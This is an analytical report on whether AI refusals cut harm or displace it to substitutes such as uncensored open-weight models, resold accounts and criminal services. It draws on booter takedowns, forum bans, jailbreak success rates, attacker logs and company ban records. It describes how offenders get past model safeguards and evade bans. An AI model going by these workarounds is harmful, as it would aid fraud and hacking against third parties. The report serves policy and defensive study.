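The closest parallel to a refusing AI model may be a booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, because it lets people with little technical skill cause harm. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month. Many customers appear to be teenagers, who use booters to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams.

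Researchers can measure the harm from booters directly, which they can seldom do with AI misuse. They run decoy computers that attackers try to use to amplify attacks, and the decoys record the victims. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly attack counts with what the trend and the time of year would predict. Vu and colleagues did the same for a later campaign, adding data from a security company and the booters' own published totals.

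| Date | What closed | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Booter section of the forum HackForums | 30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Webstresser, a large booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | 15 booter web addresses | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | 49 booter web addresses | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| May 2023 | 13 booter web addresses | No clear effect | – |

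Attacks fall around Christmas in some years even without police action, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. Estimates for December 2018 also differ. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet providers and a major exchange point, and likewise found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues say this reduction was smaller than the one they estimated, possibly because Kopp and colleagues studied only a few months and couldn't adjust for seasonal changes.

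Before the FBI's seizures in December 2018, three large booters shared the market with many small ones. The seizures closed two of the three. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market as it recovered, and attacks began growing again the following March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

The larger 2022 campaign hit 48 booters, about half of those operating. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and most used a new web address that resembled the old one. The returning sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, but that drop overstated the campaign's success, because the number of attacks recovered within six weeks. New booters, or different ways of attacking, must have made up the difference. Small newcomers probably accounted for most of it, since the two large surviving booters, which carried out more than half of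 all self-reported attacks, grew no faster than before.

Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator put his source code up for sale. Police seized 11 booters in May 2023, including nine they had seized before, and all 11 came back. Visits to the sites that had returned after the first seizures fell by 70 percent but recovered in two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first seizures drove out the less committed customers and operators, and that those who remained were harder to discourage.

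Knowing about other booters probably helped customers switch. Of 653,107 internet addresses that tried to reach the seized sites, about a quarter visited more than one of them, though an address doesn't always correspond to one person. The other three-quarters may have known only one booter. A website that listed booters had closed after the first seizures, and booters were becoming hard to find through search engines, so these customers had few ways to find another.

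Even a small obstacle put many customers off. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of those who had paid one large booter through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. But the figure covers only that booter, and customers who didn't want to use Bitcoin could have moved to another.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried addressing customers directly instead. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets, which had followed a similar pattern, kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. An AI refusal also reaches people as they look for help, so a clear warning in it might deter some of them, though a user who has typed a request may be closer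 to acting than someone searching.

### Banned communities

Booters advertised in the forum section that closed in October 2016, and customers compared them there. The section carried out no attacks itself, but attacks fell for longer after it closed than after any of the seizures. This suggests that making substitutes harder to find can matter as much as removing a supplier. However, police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the weeks before, which may explain part of the fall. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later attempts failed to become popular.

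When hateful communities are banned, the people who move elsewhere may also become worse. In 2015, Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied those two forums in 2017. More of the forums' members left Reddit than would have been expected without the bans, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. The forums they moved to on Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful. Data from Reddit alone couldn't show what the people who left were doing elsewhere.

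In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that had left Reddit for websites of their own. One consisted of supporters of Donald Trump and the other of "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships and often blame women for it. Both communities had fewer posts, newcomers and active users after the move. Signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters but did not change consistently among the incels.

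Both communities shrank when they moved, and in one of them the people who moved were more extreme. Whether this means less harm depends on where the harm comes from. If it comes from the volume of abuse, a community that posts half as much would have to be twice as abusive per post to do as much damage. But if it comes from the few members who might commit violence, a small radical group could be more dangerous than a large mild one, and post counts would not show this.

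A refusal is less likely to create such groups, because someone using a chatbot usually has no fellow users to follow. But someone who turns to a forum after a refusal may find a community there as well as an answer.

### Four features compared

Four factors could explain why harm fell in some cases and returned in others: how long people's motives last, how good the substitute is, how easily they can find it, and whether suppliers respond to demand.

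| Case | Motive | Best substitute | Ease of finding it | Suppliers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | Intense, but often temporary | Less acceptable to many people | Varied | None | Lasting fall in deaths |
| Sri Lankan pesticides | Intense, but often temporary | Usually less deadly | Easy | Permitted products stayed on sale | Large fall in deaths, many poisonings continued |
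| OxyContin | Often dependence | Generic oxycodone or heroin | Easy in many areas | Strong | Deaths moved, then probably rose |
| Dark-web markets | Profit for dealers, varied for buyers | Nearly identical markets | Easy for experienced users | Strong | Trade recovered and grew |
| Booters | Often grudges and games | Nearly identical services | Harder for a few weeks | Strong | Attacks recovered within 3 to 13 weeks |
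| Reddit communities | Company and shared beliefs | Smaller copies | Easy for committed members | Members built new sites | Fewer people, more extreme in one case |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features statistically, especially since strong substitutes and responsive suppliers tend to occur together. Still, the strength of people's motives explains little. Someone in a suicidal crisis has a stronger motive than a teenager who wants to win a game, but other methods of suicide mostly didn't replace gas, while the teenagers' attacks resumed in another form.

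How long a motive lasts seems to matter more, both for the individual and for the market. Many booter customers probably lost interest when their usual site disappeared, but other teenagers developed grudges the following month, and by then new booters had opened. Household gas never became poisonous again, so each new person in crisis faced the same obstacle. Closing a source temporarily delays some people, while closing it permanently, with no replacement, protects people who have not yet thought of using it.

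How dangerous the substitute was affected how much harm people suffered after switching. In Sri Lanka, many people still poisoned themselves but survived because the substitutes were less toxic. In the United States, heroin and then fentanyl were more dangerous than the pills they replaced.

### Where a refusing model fits

Users refused by an AI model are not addicted to it, so the OxyContin case probably overstates how many will turn to another source. Some are acting on a passing grudge, like many booter customers. Others, such as fraudsters, are more like dark web dealers, who had a business to protect and could move it to other markets.

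When many models can do a task equally well, a model's refusal resembles the change to OxyContin in the quality of the substitutes available. When the alternatives are weaker, it resembles the pesticide bans. Misusing a weaker AI model usually does less harm, because the victims are other people and a bungled fraud harms them less. With drugs, the user is the victim, so a substitute of poor or unpredictable quality can be more deadly. The repeated rise in deaths after OxyContin changed is therefore a poor guide to the effects of switching to a weaker AI model, though it is a better guide to the risk of building a market that later supplies something more potent.

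Finding another AI model is easier than any of the moves that dealers or booter customers had to make, because chatbots are legal, well advertised and listed in ordinary search results. Booter customers lost the whole service when police seized it, but someone whom ChatGPT refuses can keep using it for harmless parts of a project and take the remaining request elsewhere, as the operator of the Takaichi campaign apparently did.

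Suppliers also respond to demand for AI help, for example by offering uncensored models. Suppliers of these models need no stock, and seizing a web address doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so keeping a source closed is even harder than it was with booters. But most people who alter models can't afford to train a capable one themselves, so they depend on what better-funded developers have released. If no released model can do a task, these suppliers can't offer help with it until a developer releases one that can. Until then, a refusal by the few models that can do the task works more like removing toxic gas than like seizing a booter.

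## What a refused user can turn to instead

A user whose request a chatbot refuses can search the web, ask a more permissive model, buy access to a model from a reseller, pay a criminal, or run an uncensored open-weight model. The table lists these options in rough order of effort for a person with no special skills.

| Substitute | Cost | Skill needed | Quality of the help | Who can see the use |
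|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and published material | Free | Judging sources and fitting them together | Good for published facts, poor for problems specific to the user | The search engine and the websites |
| More permissive closed model | Free, or a subscription | None beyond using a chatbot | Can be close to the best available | The company that runs it |
| Resold access to a closed model | Whatever the reseller asks | Finding a reseller who delivers | The same model, usually with the same refusals | The reseller, and the developer under someone else's name |
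| Paid criminal service | Varies widely | Finding a seller and avoiding fraud | Depends on the seller | The seller, and sometimes the police |
| Uncensored open-weight model | Free to download, plus a computer or rented server | Some technical skill, less with a ready-made application | Weak for small models, months behind for the largest | Nobody, if it runs at home |

A web search provides information but leaves the work to the user. It may be enough for someone who wants to know how a scam works, but it is little help in producing 5,000 personalised scam messages within a few days.

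Buying access from a reseller lets a user reach the model through someone else's account, but the model will usually refuse the same requests. Resale is therefore most useful to people the developer has banned. It also makes the developer's records harder to interpret, because one account may include requests from many people.

Some criminal sellers do the job themselves, as the booter operators did for $10 to $20 a month. A skilled human may do more damage than the refusing model would have, so the relative harm, *q*, can exceed 1. Other sellers offer a chatbot for criminals, which is limited by the model it runs on. Either kind of seller may take the money and disappear, and the buyer is unlikely to report the fraud to the police.

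### How willing other models are to help

A user who moves to another chatbot may be refused again. Models fully refused 57 percent of the time in the pilot benchmark of terrorism-related requests, and whether a model was open or closed did not explain how strict it was. The sample had 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The safest were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The testers tried each request once and asked no follow-up questions, so the results probably understate how much help a persistent user would get.

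The average refusal rate also matters less to someone who can ask several models, because they need only one that complies and gives a good answer. If three models each refused 57 percent of requests independently, all three would refuse the same request only 19 percent of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, because developers worry about many of the same topics, so the true figure is probably higher.

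In the summer of 2026, the obvious alternative for a refused user was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of ten tasks in exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

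The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The two hacking results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit work more than its openly malicious questions. Security professionals also write exploits to test their own defences, so a request for one does not reveal a criminal purpose. A model that refuses only openly malicious requests will still help many users who don't mention their bad intentions.

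Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to be no stricter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison, but CAISI and SaferAI found a similar contrast with the previous GLM model.

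Some closed models are also weakly protected. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can still fix every copy in use.

### The supply of uncensored models

People who don't want to work around a model's safeguards can download a model without them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The compressed copies run on less powerful computers. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61 percent of those accounts had published only one.

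Altering a model used to require some understanding of how it works internally. A tool released in late 2025 automated the job, and new original altered versions rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Removing one upload of an altered model does little because other people have usually copied it. Each altered model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, many of them under other accounts, in other file formats or on other sites. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account responsible for 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of those models continued to circulate. Even if every public copy disappeared, people would still have their own downloads, and anyone could alter the original developer's model again.

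10a Labs sees the accounts that make compressed copies as the most concentrated part of the supply, because three of them made 52 percent of the copies. Acting against these accounts would affect more models than acting against the same number of producers. It would also affect legitimate users, since one of the three had converted more than 26,000 models and uncensored ones were a minor part of its work. It would mostly slow the supply of new copies, because existing copies are already available.

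Applications matter too, because a model file is of little use to someone who can't run it. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the total. Another 110 mentioned a connection to Telegram, where a user may only need to know how to send a message.

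New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the surge in uncensored models and coincided with improvements in a service that made them easy to install. The use of uncensored models may depend more on convenience than on supply, as the closure of the booter forum also suggested.

These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results in a single pass, and 10a Labs didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. The counts also measure how many applications are available, not how many people use them. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or roughly seven each. A malicious application could have thousands of users or none besides its author, and the counts don't show which substitutes offenders choose.

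Uncensored models don't always comply, either. The two in the terrorism benchmark complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, and those in a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. Removing refusals can also make a model's other answers worse.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best closed models are usually more capable than any model a person can download. Researchers often express the difference as a lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

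*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually need an expert, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

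Several newer estimates use other tests and models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added results for a newer Chinese model on three harder simulated networks.

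| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Raschka | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | About 5 months |

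The lag is longer for hacking than for general ability, at least for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a general index may overstate how useful open-weight models are to hackers as substitutes. There is also no clear evidence that the lag is still shrinking. AISI concluded in December that it had stayed roughly the same since July. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

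The lag also grows after a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. Someone refused today has to use whatever is available today, which may be several months older than the model that set the most recent record.

### Matching a past frontier

A five-month lag can mean a small or a huge difference in ability, depending on how much closed models improved in that time. The closed models released in spring 2026 were much better at hacking than their predecessors, so GLM-5.2 could match the best closed models of February and still be far behind those available when it came out in June.

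CAISI's tests show how much this depends on the task. The scores in the table are percentages, and the last column is GLM-5.2's score divided by the better closed model's score.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 relative to the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 0.96 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 0.56 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 0.53 |
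| Exploit development | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 0.53 |

Switching to GLM-5.2 would have barely lowered the score on science questions, but would have cut it by nearly half on building exploits. CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' external filters switched off, so the results are a fair starting point for thinking about *q*. But the scores don't measure harm. A half-finished exploit may be worthless to a criminal, and a model that does half as well on average may still be good enough for the one job the criminal has in mind.

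The difference can be larger on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did not in any.

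However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. If each Kimi K3 attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying can be cheap. In AISI's July tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

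Retries are much less useful against a real company. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas nine failed attempts on a guarded network might get the attacker noticed before the tenth. This fits the weakness that the security firm Irregular saw in Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models trail closed ones less in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation on track and recovering from setbacks. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

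A substitute only has to become good enough for a task once. According to Irregular, every publicly tested model scored zero on its benchmark of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so a few months later. By December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on its new networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Criminals can now do what was possible in June with a model that nobody can recall, so *q* for those tasks is close to 1. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, *q* may be as low as it was a year ago. The harm that substitutes make possible can therefore rise steadily even if they stay the same distance behind closed models, although AISI notes that this lag gives defenders a short time to prepare.

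All these estimates are for the largest open-weight models, which hardly anyone can run at home. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is even larger. Of the uncensored models that 10a Labs found, 41 percent had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or an ordinary gaming computer. Someone who wants complete privacy usually has to accept one of these, which may be behind by much more than four to seven months.

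Someone who wants better answers can rent a server or pay a company to host the model, but the provider then has at least a payment record and may be able to see the requests. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that offers an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text, typically a few characters long). At that price, processing a long novel costs a few cents. Price is unlikely to stop anyone, but the user has to give up either quality or privacy.

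### Where a web search is already enough

The simplest substitute for an AI model is the internet, and the best evidence on how well it works comes from trials that compare people using models with people using only the internet. In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran for the research organisation Active Site, the internet was a fairly good substitute for mid-2025 models, and few novices in either group completed the core tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The ratio of these rates implies a *q* of about 0.8, if success stands in for harm. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which gives almost the same ratio. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

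The trial suggests some reasons why the models didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because novices needed to see how to do the manual work. On a task that required precise design work, the models often gave wrong answers, and people who used them requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, and people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

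A search engine was a much worse substitute for a model in Zhang's trial of computer-based biology tasks, where participants only had to produce an answer, than in the trial that required laboratory work. This suggests that a search engine is a better substitute when the hard part is manual skill. That could change if newer models are better at spotting a user's mistakes from photographs. In the laboratory trial, 60 percent of the people with models had already tried using them this way.

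The terrorism benchmark graded answers and did not test whether people could use them. About a third of all responses gave more help than a web search. If full refusals gave no help, as seems likely, roughly three-quarters of the other responses must have been more helpful than the search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available. These results suggest that search is a poor substitute, though a grader's opinion of a text is weaker evidence than a novice's success or failure. As the laboratory trial suggests, an answer can look very helpful and still leave a beginner stuck.

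For hacking, comparing a model with a search engine is becoming less relevant. Kimi K3 carried out an average of 17 steps of an attack on its own, and a search engine can't carry out any. An expert who only needs to look up a command may do just as well with a search engine, but a novice who would have left the whole attack to a model can only replace it with another model.

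## What offenders do after refusals and bans

Nobody has followed a large group of refused users to see what they did next. The evidence is fragmentary and comes from posts on criminal forums, files that attackers left on computers, and AI companies' records of people they banned.

### Complaints on criminal forums

The best evidence from forums comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud communities, for threads that mentioned AI. After dropping those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, they had 97,895 threads running to 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read 3,203 closely. Of those, 600 came from random samples, and a small AI model picked the rest because they seemed to be about coding with AI.

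About a fifth of the AI model's picks were irrelevant. The rest overrepresented long technical threads about AI coding, which are rare on these forums. Other uses were far more common in the random samples. The researchers later drew a new sample of 175,290 threads running to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them.

In the two years after ChatGPT's release, sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots, supposedly made for crime. Many forum users asked for free access, and some posted chats to show that the bot would discuss illegal things at all. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners learned from these services or built working tools with them. When one much-publicised service closed, people who said they had developed it admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT or a free model.

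Forum users also shared ways to get past the refusals of mainstream models. From late 2024 they became frustrated because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. The discussion moved to open-weight models that they could run offline, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slow, needed powerful hardware and gave much worse answers. In the earlier formula, *b* (the share who get round a refusal) seems to have fallen, and some people moved to a substitute with a low *q*.

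Beginners gained little from AI, whether or not a model refused them. They could ask for a hacking tool but couldn't spot or fix the mistakes in what they got, and the forums already offered ready-made scripts that worked. A refusal prevents little harm when the person would have failed even with the model's help or already has a better script.

Experienced programmers saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary coding that there is little reason for a model to refuse. In the first half of 2026, many forum users adopted Claude for this kind of work, including routine software for illegal businesses. Refusals can't displace requests that the model fulfills, so they don't affect much of AI's usefulness to criminals.

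Hughes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safeguards work better than their failures suggest, because they make it harder to misuse AI on a large scale. A business that sends thousands of messages a day needs a way around them that works every day, and has to find a new one each time it fails, while someone who wants one answer needs it to work only once. Among crimes, AI had caught on most in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which often earn too little per attempt to cover much extra labour.

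The study gives other reasons why these businesses struggled. Google's AI summaries cut the number of people who clicked through to spam websites. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them. Refusals may well have limited the growth of AI-assisted fraud, but a shortage of victims would have limited it too.

### People who don't post

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and probably most professional gangs and government hackers. Criminals who find a profitable use for AI also have good reason to keep it secret, but the researchers argue that someone would usually start selling the method, and they found no such market. Some of the trade may have moved to Telegram or Discord, though the researchers still consider the forums large enough to show a major change.

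Some AI misuse may not show up in forum discussions. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that the security company first attributed to a team. Development files exposed by mistake later revealed that one person had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool from ByteDance, without needing an uncensored model. If the files had not been exposed, Check Point might never have learned that AI was involved.

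Hughes and colleagues also have no count of people who gave up after a refusal, the group that matters most for measuring displacement, because those people have little reason to start a thread about it. Their conclusion that offline models were much weaker describes an earlier generation of models. Their data ended in July 2026, only weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, which was about as good at short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier.

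### Which models criminals choose

Security companies disagree about whether criminals are leaving mainstream models. In June 2026, ReliaQuest, which sells AI-based security software, said that criminals' preference had shifted to uncensored open-weight models (ReliaQuest, 2026). According to its *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, these models appeal to criminals because they behave predictably, run in private and can't be cut off by a cloud provider. Many criminals seem willing to accept worse answers in return, and some forums have threads that rank the models.

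A month later, however, Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require considerable technical skill and computing power.

ReliaQuest and Walton could both be right. If the share of criminals who mainly use open-weight models rose from 10 to 25 percent in a year, ReliaQuest would be right about the trend and Walton about the majority. (These percentages are invented, since neither company gives a count of users.) Check Point Research reported in March both growing interest in self-hosted models and disappointment among people who had looked into them. Forum users estimated that a good setup would cost between $5,000 and $50,000. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

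The same person may also use both kinds of model and take only the refused tasks to an uncensored one. Asking which model they prefer would miss this displacement.

All three companies sell protection against hackers, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much criminals use AI, but no obvious reason to favour one kind of model over another. Their counts need particular care. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026. In Hughes and colleagues' data, no single AI topic had more than 100 threads in a month. A thread can contain many posts, and Flashpoint also monitors closed channels, but a gap this large shows how much a measure of criminal interest in AI depends on what the researcher counts.

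BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* analysed more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels and found that 22 percent concerned uncensored models. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, then tested some of these models. According to its *Dark AI*, none of the most popular ones could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound overall design, but essential parts were broken or only half worked, and the worst scripts didn't run. An experienced programmer could repair such a script and save some time, while a beginner would be stuck. So the same uncensored model can have a moderate *q* for an experienced programmer and a *q* near zero for a beginner.

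Criminals may be able to get better models than the ones they talk about most. A commentary in Lawfare argues that free open-weight models are already extremely useful for coordinating many hacking tasks, citing Kimi 2.5, which was competitive with the leading closed models on structured tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. If the commentary is right, *q* for routine hacking was already higher than BI.ZONE's tests suggest, at least for people who can run or rent a large model.

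Some criminals are paying to stay with closed models. ReliaQuest saw forum users looking for accounts that AI companies reserve for vetted security professionals, where the models refuse fewer hacking requests. One user claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. A seller who first asked $140 raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest couldn't verify that the seller had any accounts to sell, and Hughes and colleagues noticed more scams in 2026 in which sellers took money for nonexistent access to Claude. Even if the offers are fake, they suggest that some buyers don't consider a free uncensored model an adequate replacement. A buyer who got a working account would count towards *b* rather than *s*, the share who turn to a substitute, because they would still be using the model that had refused them.

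### Files that attackers left behind

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied what some attackers did rather than what people say about refusals in forum posts. AI coding tools often save a log of the user's requests, and Talos collected logs and related files that attackers had left exposed.

Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection, a much less favourable conclusion than that of Hughes and colleagues. Most of the attackers got models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One attacker abandoned a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. This is very direct evidence of displacement, but it is a single case.

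In another case, a model's refusals came late but still hindered the offender. A person with little understanding of programming asked for software to run denial-of-service attacks and got a basic version before the model began refusing. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs to attack with. But the software needed repairs that the person couldn't make alone, and every further step required another long argument with the model.

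Talos probably disagrees with Hughes and colleagues partly because they observed different people. Suppose a model refuses 100 people, of whom 60 give up, 30 get round the refusal and 10 switch to another model. If only those who carry on leave useful files, an analyst who recovered all 40 sets would conclude that 75 percent of people got round the refusal, when the true share, *b*, is 30 percent. Forum posts may instead understate *b*, because people whose requests went through have no need to ask strangers for help.

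Many of the logs concerned tasks that security professionals also do, such as looking for software flaws. Safeguards may have become much better at stopping openly criminal requests while still letting through many that look like legitimate work.

In both sources, results depended on the user's skill. Talos found that beginners could produce harmful software that technically worked but could hardly improve or maintain it, while experts built impressive attack systems.

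### What AI companies can see

AI companies have the most detailed records of misuse, but those records normally stop when a user leaves. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger set because the records were detailed enough to classify the techniques used. Two-thirds of the users (560) had used Claude to develop malware.

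Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 according to the threat the user posed, how much Claude could contribute to the harm, and the actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

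Displacement could produce the same pattern. Writing a phishing email is easy, and many other models can do it, so the least dangerous offenders may be the first to leave a strict model. Suppose 33 of 100 offenders on Claude are medium-risk or higher. If 41 of the low-risk offenders move to another model and nothing else changes, 33 of the remaining 59, or 56 percent, are medium-risk or higher, even though no offender has become more dangerous.

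Some details fit this explanation. Between the two halves of the year, phishing fell by 8.6 percent and development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12 percent, while searching for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent. But Guru and colleagues say that the number of people using AI for hacking grew, so departures probably don't explain all of the change. To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know whether the phishing writers who left had stopped phishing or switched to something else.

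Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that hackers increasingly used AI in late 2025 to research targets, deceive people and develop malware, and that it made them more productive. Such growth could occur even if many people gave up after refusals, because the activity Google sees comes from people who continued and from newcomers.

An AI company usually learns that someone is using several models only if that person keeps returning to that company's model, as the operator of the Takaichi campaign did. If the operator had done all the paperwork with DeepSeek, OpenAI's records would have shown only a refused request, and the operator would have looked much like someone who gave up.

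### Coming back after a ban

A ban also cuts off harmless help, so it gives people a stronger reason than a refusal does to switch to another source or to open another account with the same company. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and requests for services that evade bans, similar to the trade that social media bans created years earlier. Many customers wanted a cheap premium account because they had reached their usage limits, not because they had been banned.

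Bans can also make refusals harder to defeat. Check Point Research describes a forum discussion in which people looking for ways past Claude's refusals learned that easy public methods were no longer available. Other users explained that developing new methods was expensive because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts used to test them. So bans may reduce *b* by making experimentation more expensive, even if most banned users return.

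The best-documented case of a user returning after a ban involved an account banned for violent content. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers had decided that the account did not show credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI did not tell the police.

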